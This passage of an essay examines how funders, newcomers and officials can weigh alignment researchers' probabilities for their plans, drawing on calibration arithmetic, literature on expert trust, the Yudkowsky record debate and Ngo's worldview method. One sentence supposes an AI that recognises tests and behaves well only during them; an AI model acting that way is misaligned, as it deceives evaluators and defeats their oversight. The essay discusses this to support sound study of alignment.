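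Alignment plans tend to produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a plan needs a breakthrough within ten years. A researcher gives the breakthrough a 5% chance of happening in each year, 50% in total, and learns only whether it has happened yet.

| Years without the breakthrough | Probability that the plan will succeed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 9 | 9% |

This researcher should expect their probability to fall slightly in almost every year. These falls are consistent with good calibration because a breakthrough would raise the probability to 100%. After three years, there is a 15% chance that the breakthrough has happened and an 85% chance that the researcher's probability is 41%, which averages to 50%. So three years without a breakthrough would have been enough to lower even a calibrated researcher's probability from 50%, as happened to Wentworth.

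Larger falls can also be consistent with calibration. A calibrated researcher who starts at 50% can have as much as a two in three chance of dropping to 25% at some point, if their probability otherwise rises to 100%. For one who starts at 90%, the chance of ever dropping that far is at most about 13%. A fall from 90% to 25% is therefore much stronger evidence that the original number was too high than a fall from 50% to 25%.

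Several calibrated researchers could all become less hopeful about their plans. If five such researchers had independent plans like the one in the table, there would be a 44% chance that all five had lowered their probabilities after three years. Real plans are less independent, because faster AI progress brings the deadline closer for all of them. The histories of the plans in this section are also well known partly because something went wrong with them.

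Nobody has a record of enough stated probabilities and outcomes to show whether alignment researchers are calibrated. If 20 independent plans each had a 50% chance of success, for example, the probability that three or fewer would succeed is only about one in 800, so that result would count heavily against researchers who had given those plans 50%. The revisions give some evidence about smaller predictions, and Wentworth's record on those is mixed. He missed his target for the algorithms, underestimated how fast the theory would develop, and by his own account was too hopeful about the field.

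Carlsmith has also criticised his own forecasting. In 2021, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. By the averaging rule, he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely. He had also given a 65% chance that people would build the dangerous kind of AI by then, and he realised that his 5% therefore implied a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if they did. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be much more worried than that.

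A researcher can test a plan's probability the same way. In 2021, Wentworth might have imagined reaching the end of 2024 with no agreement in the field and no working product, then estimated how likely that was and what chance he would then give his plan. If he thought this outcome was 60% likely and would have lowered his probability to 20% in response, he would have needed a probability of 95% in the other 40% of cases to justify 50% overall. That would have been a sign that 50% was too high.

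However, Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old number. A person who realises they were wrong should change their credence as far as the evidence requires, even if they would once have thought such a large change very unlikely. Listeners also have a reason not to punish researchers for these changes. The fall in Wentworth's probability is visible because he reported on his plan every year, including the failures. A researcher who gave 50% in 2021 and never mentioned it again would have a tidier record but be much less useful to anyone deciding what to believe now.

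### Plans with stated odds in 2026

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers' work obsolete. ARC wants to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour, so that people can predict what it will do in new situations. At present, people have to run a language model to find out how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem. ARC hopes to calculate such rates from the network's internal workings, including how often it would do something catastrophic that has never shown up in tests. Developers could then train the network to make the estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour as low as possible.

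Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation won't be much harder than training the network. If those chances were 90% and 45%, there would be a roughly 40% chance that ARC is right about both. His 10% estimate would then mean that, even if ARC is right, it has only about a one in four chance of reaching its goals in time.

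This 10% concerns a different plan from the 50% he gave amplification, with more demanding goals and a deadline, so the lower number doesn't mean that he has lost confidence. He considers 10% high enough to justify the work. He estimates that ARC's research over the next few years, including some smaller benefits, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%, and he thinks few other options are as good.

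An ARC researcher has described the state of each part of the plan in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*:

- For one simple kind of network, ARC can estimate the average output more efficiently than by running the network on random examples.
- It doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find the structure a network has learned and use it to improve such estimates. The researcher would regard continued failure on simple examples as a serious warning.
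- It has spent very little time on applying its methods to real-world data.
- It has also spent little time recently on deciding what the AI should be aligned to, and won't be able to test its ideas about that for years.
- Nobody at ARC seems able to explain how an optional further tool would work. It would detect when an AI's answers look good for the wrong reasons.

A listener who knows this can follow the plan much more closely than one who knows only the 10%. Christiano adds that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ARC will discover within a year that its plan has failed. If the year passes without that discovery, Christiano's probability should rise to 20% under the averaging rule, because an even chance of 0% and 20% averages to 10%. If the chance of discovering failure is 30%,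 his probability should rise to about 14%. If ARC passes its early tests and he still says 10% in August 2027, a listener should ask what bad news has offset the good.

The AI Futures Project's plan will be harder to judge by its outcome. Its authors gave a 5–20% chance that something like it would happen, and Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it did. In its announcement, the project calls the plan plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, describes the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to monitor nearly all advanced AI chips. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to solve alignment. Superintelligence arrives around 2040.

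According to 80,000 Hours, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But a long pause is risky, partly because a country might have hidden some chips. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that secretly building a dangerously powerful AI on the rest would take somewhat more than a decade. Observers should know within a few years whether governments have taken the first step. The group also estimates an 80–95% chance that neither the plan nor anything like it will happen, in which case nobody will find out whether the 15% was right.

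## How can an outsider tell which alignment researcher to trust?

Few of these plans will succeed or fail soon enough to help someone who has to choose between researchers now. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophy paper, describes how outsiders can choose when experts disagree, either by trying to settle the question themselves or by working out which expert is more reliable. Outsiders are unlikely to succeed at the first without the experts' training, so philosophers have mostly studied how they might judge the experts.

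Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their past records. Goldman thinks records may be the best of these, but nobody in alignment has a record of completed plans, so an outsider has to rely on the other four.

### Arguments a novice can't follow

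Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't check it and exoteric if a novice can. When Wentworth argues that different minds will form the same abstractions, most readers can't tell whether his mathematics supports the claim. But they can find out whether anyone has built the measuring instruments he hoped for, and compare his timetable with the pace of other young sciences.

A novice can also learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts all of her opponent's evidence and the opponent never rebuts hers, she probably knows more about the subject. This is unusually easy to observe among alignment researchers, because they argue in public comment threads. A missing reply is weak evidence, though. Christiano never answered Wei Dai's questions about his 50% estimate, but he may have been busy. Goldman also warns against trusting quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached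 witness can give them without knowing much.

This kind of evidence is most useful for identifying a researcher who hasn't considered a well-known objection. It is little help in choosing between Christiano and his critics at MIRI, since each side has known the other's arguments for years. An outsider could still ask each researcher for the best objection to their own view, then ask the researcher's opponents whether the objection was stated fairly.

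### Agreement and credentials

Goldman gives a precise condition for when a second expert's agreement adds something to the first's. If X and Y both endorse a plan, the likelihood ratio for the two endorsements is

[P(X endorses | plan works) / P(X endorses | plan fails)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, plan works) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, plan fails)]

Suppose X is a senior researcher and Y is a colleague who endorses 90% of the plans she endorses, whether or not they will work. Y's endorsement then adds no evidence to hers. If he instead endorses 90% of her plans that will work but only 60% of those that won't, his endorsement multiplies the odds that a plan will work by 1.5. His agreement counts even if he learned everything he knows about the plan from her, because he would have caught some of her mistakes. A listener can therefore ask Y which of X's ideas he has rejected, and why.

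In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are generally worthless. One reason they can have value is that people may choose carefully whom to follow. If a student compared several research groups before joining one, her choice is some evidence of that group's quality, even if she now believes whatever its leader believes.

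When experts are divided, the larger camp isn't necessarily right. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't advise a novice to side with them, because he assumes creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than the scientists do. Similarly, the enthusiasm of fifty members of one founder's research programme may deserve less weight than the doubts of three critics who reached them separately.

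Goldman also sees credentials as a form of agreement, because institutions award them to people who have mastered what the institution considers basic. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can train models, but no institution tests how well people predict whether alignment plans will succeed. Grants are hard to interpret too, since a funder may sensibly support a plan with a 10% chance of success.

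Goldman thinks a novice can extend trust from a few experts with proven records to the people those experts train or recommend. In alignment, this works only for parts of the job. Someone who has built systems that plainly work can vouch for a colleague's engineering, but nobody has yet shown that they can predict whether a whole alignment plan will succeed.

### Interests

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who can't assess the research can often find out who paid for it.

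Researchers who propose alignment plans have obvious interests. They want funding, colleagues and a reason to believe they haven't wasted years. These interests can bias their probabilities in either direction. A researcher who is raising funds does best with a middling probability, because a plan that is certain to succeed hardly needs more money and a hopeless one doesn't deserve any. Pessimism can be useful too, for example to an organisation that campaigns for limits on AI.

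When a researcher says that her own plan has stalled, a listener can usually believe her, because the statement goes against her interest. Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals goes against his interest less, because he also argues that 10% is enough to justify the work.

An interest that the whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman notes that a research community competing for money may habitually exaggerate how strong its evidence is, especially to outsiders. If every member does this, an outsider won't discover it by consulting more of them.

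### When a gut feeling deserves trust

A researcher's probability rests partly on intuition, as Wentworth admitted about his timeline. Two psychologists with opposite views of intuition once tried to settle when it deserves trust. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who could often think of a good course of action without comparing it with others. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each one would do, even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

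Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agree on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. People can also develop skill in environments that involve chance, such as poker, where good bets pay off more often over many hands.

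The judgments that make up an estimate of an alignment plan meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Judgment | Are there reliable cues? | Does the researcher get practice and feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this experiment work next month? | Often | Yes, many times a year |
| Which of two methods will score higher on a test? | Some | Little, because she rarely sees how the method she rejected would have done |
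| Will the whole project take six years? | Some, from similar projects | A few times in a career |
| Will developers adopt the technique? | Perhaps | Very little |
| Will the method still work on AI far more capable than any tested? | Nobody knows | None |

A test of picking the better of two published ideas shows why both conditions matter. Researchers did no better than chance, even though the descriptions contained cues that a trained language model could use. The researchers had apparently never had the opportunity to learn those cues.

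Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job but not others. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence, because frequent feedback on short-term judgments makes people confident about long-term ones, where feedback is rare and ambiguous. An alignment researcher whose experiments usually work may feel equally sure that her method will control a superintelligence.

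A listener can't tell from a researcher's confidence whether her judgment is well founded. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make them very sure. This may happen to a researcher who has heard the same argument from five colleagues.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. An AI that could recognise tests and behaved well only during them would mislead researchers in a similar way, because every test would make them more confident in a method that had failed.

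An outsider could therefore rely on the researcher's hunch about next month's experiment but ask for an argument when the claim is about superintelligence. He could also suggest a premortem, Klein's method in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member spends two minutes writing down why. People find more problems when they assume the failure is certain. The outsider can see whether the team has answers to the reasons it lists, and whether junior members have worries that the leader never mentioned, though he can't tell which reasons are sound.

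### Cognitive islands

A patient doesn't need medical training to notice that he has recovered. Some fields offer novices no such test. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only someone who is already an expert in it can recognise another expert. This happens when novices can't test expertise in the field itself or in another field linked to it. Nguyen suggests morality and art as likely examples. Few people can check a result in particle physics, but it isn't a cognitive island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work.

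Alignment research has some links of this kind, since it overlaps with machine learning and ordinary users can tell whether a chatbot does what they ask. But these links mostly support claims about present systems. Claims about the nature of agency, or about AI that nobody has built, are much more isolated. Nguyen calls a field that is nearly cut off in this way a cognitive swamp, and gives high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example.

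In such a field, people risk choosing experts who share their mistakes. A reader who suspects that alignment is hopeless may think pessimists have the best judgment, learn from them, and then use what he has learned to decide whom to trust next. A reader who began as an optimist could go just as far in the other direction. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to readers who are neither lazy nor dishonest. For the same reason, two officials who disagree about alignment can't easily settle the matter by appointing a panel of experts, because they will want different people on it.

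The philosopher Michael Cholbi reached a bleaker conclusion about moral advice, that only people who don't need an expert can recognise one. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between needing no expert and being unable to recognise one. In one of his examples, a man has good moral judgment in general but often misjudges what will cause racial offence. He trusts his friend Jed on that subject because Jed has shown good sense on subjects the man can judge for himself.

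A reader of an alignment plan can do the same by checking a sample of its claims. Suppose 95% of the claims he can check are correct if the author is careful, and 70% if she is careless. He first thinks she is equally likely to be either. If he checks five claims and all are correct, the probability that she is careful rises to 82%. If one of the five is wrong, it falls to 36%. A programmer could check a post's claims about code, and an economist its claims about competition between developers.

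Outsiders can use the claims they can check to judge a researcher's other claims only if skill in one part of the subject goes with skill in the others. It may not, because expertise can be fractionated, meaning that a person is skilled at some tasks in a field but not at others. Careful footnotes are good evidence that an author reports experiments accurately, but much weaker evidence that she can foresee how a superintelligence will behave.

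Nguyen also describes a student whose academic adviser keeps challenging his considered views with arguments that the student comes to recognise as better. The student can use his own judgment to conclude that the adviser knows more than he does. Similarly, an outsider does better to trust the alignment researcher whose good reasons have most often changed his mind than the one who has most often agreed with him, though he has to watch for writers who are merely persuasive.

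Outsiders who can't judge a researcher's theory can sometimes judge a product built on it. Wentworth and Lorell tried to build an image editor that would have let anyone see whether their ideas about concepts worked in practice. Novices would have learned more from a working editor than from another theorem. The project failed, but that doesn't refute the theory, since the practical work may have gone wrong for other reasons.

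### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Goldman's main hope for novices is that esoteric claims, which only specialists can assess, can become exoteric, so that anyone can check them. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

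The best-known attempt to judge a writer on AI risk this way concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay that treated the extinction of humanity by AI as almost certain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, worried that many readers, especially newcomers, were adopting this view because of who held it. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that they shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He gave these examples:

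- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected that a few programmers with little computing power could make a discovery that let an AI rapidly improve itself and transform the world. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.
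- By the early 2010s, he put the risk of catastrophe at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks still had large gaps.
- In 2016, he gave a central place to an argument from the mathematics of consistent choice, which later critics said implies little about how AI will behave.

Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Garfinkel regarded only the nanotechnology and 2001 predictions as fairly clear failures. He also called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better.

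Failed predictions are much weaker evidence of overconfidence when a critic has searched for them. Suppose two forecasters each made 40 unrelated predictions and gave every one an 80% chance. One is calibrated, so about 8 of her predictions fail, while the other is overconfident and about 16 of his fail. A critic who searches a complete record for six failures has an 84% chance of finding them in the calibrated forecaster's record, and will almost certainly find them in the other's. Six failures found this way therefore favour overconfidence by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If the critic had picked six predictions without knowing how they turned out, and all six had failed, the ratio would be 64.

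Garfinkel later explained that he had intended his examples to show that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, which would have been closer to choosing them by a rule. But he used the examples that came to mind first, realised he couldn't defend the claim, and dropped it without telling readers how he had chosen the examples. He also wrote that he had not properly supported the post's main conclusion, because he had never weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long experience and his role in developing the arguments. He would have added caveats to the example about consistent choice or left it out.

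Garfinkel still thought the record suggested a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to the kind of silly school essay anyone might have written. He answered that very few young people conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then devote years to preventing it. He also denied that pioneers are always the best judges of their own ideas. The first person to take a theory seriously may have been early because they were too confident.

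The strongest reply to Garfinkel's post came from the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who commented that for original thinkers "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People who never make bold claims have no failures to list. A record also looks worse if someone publishes their independent impressions rather than their overall credences, which have usually moved toward what everyone else thinks. A fair comparison would therefore search other people's records for failures too. In the 2008 debate, for instance, Hanson praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

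Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction may be the most relevant to someone weighing an alignment plan, because he was judging his own project and was far too hopeful. It is less useful for judging his present pessimism, which mostly concerns other people's projects. A record is most useful for predictions of the same kind, so a listener should look first at a researcher's earlier estimates of her own plans.

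### When the experts are far apart

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly.

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
| Middle half of answers | 14% to 50% |
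| Full range | 5% to 95% |

Nine people gave 70% or more. Someone who adopted the answer of one person picked at random from all these leaders would have about a one in four chance of getting an answer of 14% or below, and about the same chance of getting 50% or above.

Because the respondents were all estimating the same thing, the spread of their answers gives a rough idea of how large their errors are. The odds at 50% are about six times the odds at 14%. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, a typical answer differs from the middle one by a factor of nearly four in the odds. Any error the whole group shares would come on top of that. But some of the spread comes from how people interpreted the question, since several said they wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it.

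Different expectations about when AI will arrive explain little of the disagreement about risk. The median respondent expected AI able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2033, and people who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. But the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

These are estimates of catastrophe, not of any plan's success. Attendees also disagreed in the notes they wrote for the meeting, which come closer to that subject. Some thought that alignment could be solvable and that researchers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable models. They also disagreed about whether having AI do the alignment research is a real strategy or just a hope.

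When experts disagree this much, a listener learns much less from one researcher's estimate than her experience might suggest. He can use the median as a starting point, but he shouldn't treat it as precise, because the 59 people read the same essays and know one another, so their estimates aren't independent. The disagreement also shows that the shared evidence doesn't settle the question. Asking someone at 10% and someone at 70% which facts they dispute would be more useful than polling another fifty people.

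### Who gets asked

One critic of the survey argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, given them influential essays on those ideas to read, and then reported the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but thought the essays had less effect than the critic supposed. Others noted that some groups, such as academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development, hold quite different views.

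The answers depend heavily on who is asked. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding the few answers of zero, the middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%. That question was narrower, because it excluded disempowerment and other causes of extinction, but the difference at the low end is enormous.

Selection affects arguments as well as people. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gives this as one reason to distrust very high estimates of the risk, such as 80% by 2070. If people who worry about AI spend years looking for reasons to worry, and nobody spends as long looking for reasons not to, even an open-minded reader will meet more arguments for danger than against it. A critic replied that people have put a lot of effort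 into both sides, and that readers can examine the existing arguments instead of guessing at ones nobody has found.

Estimates of a particular plan have the opposite bias, because people who think a plan will fail don't usually work on it. Suppose 100 equally well-informed people look at a plan. Forty give it a 5% chance, forty give it 10%, fifteen give it 20% and five give it 50%, for an average of 11.5%. If only those at 20% or above join, the average among those working on it is 27.5%, even if nobody exaggerated or changed their mind. The public may hear only the 50% estimate, because the five most hopeful people are also the most likely to lead the work and write about it.

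Sceptics could correct this impression, but someone who gives a plan a 5% chance of success and moves on to other work seldom publishes the number. A funder can look for these people, such as researchers who considered joining and chose something else, or advisers who recommended against a grant. They have often studied the plan closely and have less reason to defend it than the people working on it.

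### The cost of discounting

Once listeners know about selection and bias, they may start to discount every number they hear. One reader of Sempere's essay, who put the risk from AI at about 5%, found the arguments of experts who think the risk is high fairly persuasive, but lowered the resulting estimate because of worries about the experts' community. The reader added that such discounting probably gives those experts a reason to state more extreme probabilities.

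Suppose listeners start at 10% and move halfway toward whatever a researcher says about her plan. If she believes 40% and says so, they end at 25%. To bring them to 40%, she has to say 70%. If listeners notice the exaggeration and start moving only a third of the way, she has to say 100% to get the same result. An honest colleague who says 40% now leaves them at 20%, so the larger discount mostly hurts the person who didn't exaggerate.

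Another reader agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign that people were responding to it. Garfinkel thinks that extreme estimates of the risk lead some people to dismiss the subject, so a researcher who wants to persuade officials may have the opposite incentive, to sound moderate. A listener therefore can't tell from incentives alone whether a particular estimate is too high or too low.

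An outsider can avoid rewarding exaggeration by discounting individual researchers' estimates instead of the whole field's. To do that, he needs predictions he can check, such as a researcher's forecasts for her next few experiments, published before she runs them. Accurate forecasts wouldn't show that she is right about superintelligence. But if she habitually says 70% when she believes 40%, he will see within months that her predictions come true less often than she claims, and he can correct her numbers without lowering those of her more careful colleagues.

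## Should others act on the number or on the researcher's advice?

A listener who has corrected a researcher's probability still has to decide what to do with it. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Richard Ngo, 2022) suggests that when experts have incompatible worldviews, the listener should ask what each would advise and look for a compromise between their recommendations, rather than average their credences and act on the result.

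A worldview, in Ngo's sense, can be an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's way of seeing things, as long as you can work out its position without consulting other worldviews. He doesn't recommend the procedure for simple facts. If you half remember a statistic and a friend has just looked it up, it's better to use your friend's figure.

### Where averaging goes wrong

Ngo gives the example of a student thinking about applying to MIT. On one view, the student will probably get in but regret going. On another, the student has almost no chance but would be happy there. If you average the two views separately on whether the student will get in and how happy they would be there, the student seems to have a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, although both views imply that applying isn't worth much effort.

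The same thing can happen with an alignment plan. Suppose one researcher trusts the technique but doubts that developers will use it, and another thinks the reverse.

| | Technique works | Developers use it, if it works | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average each answer, then multiply | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both researchers give the plan a 9% chance, but a listener who averages their answers question by question gives it 25%.

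He could avoid this by averaging only the last column. Ngo accepts that this is less naive but thinks people seldom do it. He also argues that final estimates are hard to combine when they measure how good an outcome would be. If someone multiplied all their values by 1,000, they would make the same choices, but their values would dominate any sum. This is a good reason not to add up different people's estimates of value, but it doesn't apply to a listener who only wants the probability that one plan will succeed, because probabilities already share a scale.

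Voting can have the same problem as averaging. In the comments under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo pointed out that voting on each question separately can produce decisions that conflict. Suppose a funder has $2 million and three advisers, and could spend $1 million each on staff, computers and a prize. One adviser wants staff and computers, another wants staff and the prize, and the third wants computers and the prize. Each item gets two votes out of three, so following the votes would cost $3 million. If the advisers vote on one item at a time and stop when the money runs out, the funder leaves out whichever item comes last.

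### Combining advice

Ngo compares his alternative to a parliament. Each worldview gets votes according to how useful the listener expects its advice to be, and uses them on the decisions that matter most by its standards. Suppose a funder listens to a theorist who mainly wants to train young researchers and an engineer who mainly wants to buy computing power. They can trade so that each controls the part of the budget that matters more to them. Since each funds the most valuable things first, half the budget usually achieves more than half of what either could achieve with all of it.

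Under this approach, an expert can deserve influence despite badly calibrated numbers. A researcher who says 90% when the evidence supports 50% may still rank the options correctly, in which case correcting the number wouldn't change her advice. Someone can also predict accurately but give useless advice. In the comments, Ngo imagined a forecaster who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that individuals can't affect the future. That forecaster would not know how to spend a grant.

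Ngo admits that advice is harder to check than predictions. A person who gets advice on a dozen careers enters only one, and never learns how good the rest of the advice was. The negotiation may also be difficult, because delegates bargain well only if they understand one another's views, and the method is meant for people who can't understand one another's views. Ngo replies that most people have an intuitive sense of a fair compromise, even if nobody can write down an exact procedure for finding one.

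### Two objections

One commenter on the essay called the policy approach "totally the wrong direction" because, like averaging, it treats each expert as a black box. In the commenter's view, a worldview usually consists of a few claims about how things work and covers little else, so two worldviews can mostly be combined. Suppose one expert believes that no AI can have both of the properties an easy solution to alignment would need, and another believes that ordinary methods solve most problems in the end. Both claims may hold in many other areas, but one of them must fail for alignment. The commenter thought that a listener who can't tell which one fails should say so, and that a compromise would only hide the contradiction.

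Ngo agreed that people should examine the reasoning behind experts' views when they can. But some worldviews conflict as a whole, as when an environmentalist and a free-market economist each expect the details to support their own side. A listener may also have to act before anyone has found the mistake. The commenter ended by suggesting that the two of them might not disagree after all. The objection does show that a listener with a month to spare should first use it to find the claim that the experts dispute, and negotiate between their policies only if the month runs out.

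Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised the other objection under Garfinkel's post. Ngo had written there that deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and matters less for choosing specific probabilities. Shah replied that this was true for researchers but not for people who have to make decisions now. One of his examples was whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. If the chance is 99.99%, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000, because AI destroys humanity in the rest. If it is 50%, prevention matters in half of all cases.

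Ngo answered that a funder shouldn't adopt that one number without asking how much Yudkowsky thinks money for AI can achieve, which Ngo guessed was very little. Shah came to think Ngo's method was a reasonable way to defer, but noted that it still needs numbers. For example, if a funder divides money among experts according to weights, cutting one expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget. Shah preferred to set the weights partly by experts' beliefs. He scored past advice 7 out of 10 as a guide to an expert's future usefulness but only 1 out of 10 for ease of checking. He gave beliefs 3 and 5 on the same two measures.

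Garfinkel also predicted that funders, career advisers and people choosing careers would say they highly value a good estimate of the risk. They probably would, but people can want a number that wouldn't change their decision. Whether the number changes a decision depends on the options, and a simple case is a funder choosing which of two plans to fund.

### Four million dollars and two plans

Suppose a funder has $4 million to divide between a plan with a 50% chance of success and a plan with a 10% chance. Both figures are correct, and the plans' outcomes are independent. The 50% plan already has nearly all the money its small team can use, while the 10% plan is short of computing power.

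| Extra money | Chance for the 50% plan | Chance for the 10% plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| $1 million | 50.5% | 12.0% |
| $2 million | 50.8% | 13.2% |
| $3 million | 51.0% | 13.9% |
| $4 million | 51.1% | 14.2% |

The funder wants at least one plan to work, so improving one plan helps only if the other fails. The first million would add 0.5 points to the 50% plan, which would make a difference in the 90% of cases where the other plan fails. That is a gain of 0.45 points. Given to the 10% plan, it would add 2 points, which would make a difference in half of all cases, for a gain of 1 point. In general, the next million should go to the 50% plan if

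Δa × (1 − b) > Δb × (1 − a)

where a and b are the current chances of the 50% plan and the 10% plan, and Δa and Δb are the amounts by which a million dollars would raise them.

The best division gives $1 million to the 50% plan and $3 million to the 10% plan, for a 57.4% chance that at least one works. Giving all $4 million to the 50% plan raises that chance only from 55% to 56.0%. A funder who backed the likelier plan would therefore get less than half of the possible improvement, even though the researcher's 50% was accurate.

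If the 50% plan were about to lose half its team because it couldn't pay them, the answer could easily be the opposite. Others can't tell from the 50% which situation the plan is in.

The funder also loses little if the 50% is wrong. If the true figure is 25% but extra money would add as many percentage points as before, the best division is still $1 million and $3 million. If the researcher's estimate of what the money would add was also twice the true amount, giving all $4 million to the 10% plan would be better, but by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. This supports Ngo's view that overconfidence can leave good advice unchanged, at least when the options differ as much as these do.

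A funder should therefore ask each researcher what another million dollars would change. Christiano's estimate of how far ARC's work could cut the risk of an AI takeover is closer to what a funder needs than the 10% probability he gives for success. Few researchers will say that their own plan has enough money, so it may help to ask where they would send the million if they couldn't spend it themselves.

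### The funder, the newcomer and the official

The funder in the example divided the money only because each extra million achieved less than the one before. Real funders also have reason to spread their grants because they don't fully trust their own comparisons. In *Worldview Diversification*, a grantmaker explains that it finds several worldviews plausible and so doesn't put everything into its best guess. *The Train to Crazy Town* suggests that going "all in" on the option with the best expected result may suit ideal agents but is too risky for everyone else. A funder can use a stated probability to reject plans with almost no chance of success, but should otherwise give that probability much less weight than the effect of the grant.

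A new researcher can't spread a career across plans in the same way. Under Ngo's parliamentary method, the chance of choosing a policy is proportional to its votes, so a newcomer who gives two plans weights of 70% and 30% would draw lots between them with those odds. This could work well for a group, though it seems a strange way to choose a career. If 100 such newcomers drew lots, about 70 would join one plan and 30 the other, whereas all 100 would join the same plan if each chose the favourite.

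Of the three listeners, newcomers should probably give the number the least weight, since they also need a model to work from. They can use it to rule out plans that nearly everyone considers hopeless, or to choose between plans that seem equally good. Otherwise, whether they understand a plan and could improve it matters more. Ngo makes the related argument that people do better in the long run by developing one worldview they understand well than by following several they only half understand.

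An official has to ask what happens if the plan fails. Suppose failure leads to a catastrophe unless there are other safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of these catastrophes. Suppose also that they cost a tenth as much as a catastrophe would destroy. They are then worth keeping if

½ × (1 − p) > 1/10

where p is the plan's chance of success, which means whenever p is below 80%. The official should keep them whether the researcher says 10% or 50%, and has no need to find out which is right.

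If the safeguards cost three tenths as much as a catastrophe would destroy, they are worth keeping only when p is below 40%. The official should then keep them at 10% and drop them at 50%, so Shah is right that the credence matters. But the official should correct the researcher's figure before using it. If that figure is about as informative as the clinical trial forecasts, hearing "better than even" should raise an official's probability from 10% to only 16%, far below 40%. Wrongly dropping a safeguard is also harder to fix than wrongly keeping one, because the official can usually remove a safeguard later but may be unable to introduce one in time. The official should therefore require very strong support for a researcher's optimism before counting it against a safeguard.

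### When belief in the number changes the outcome

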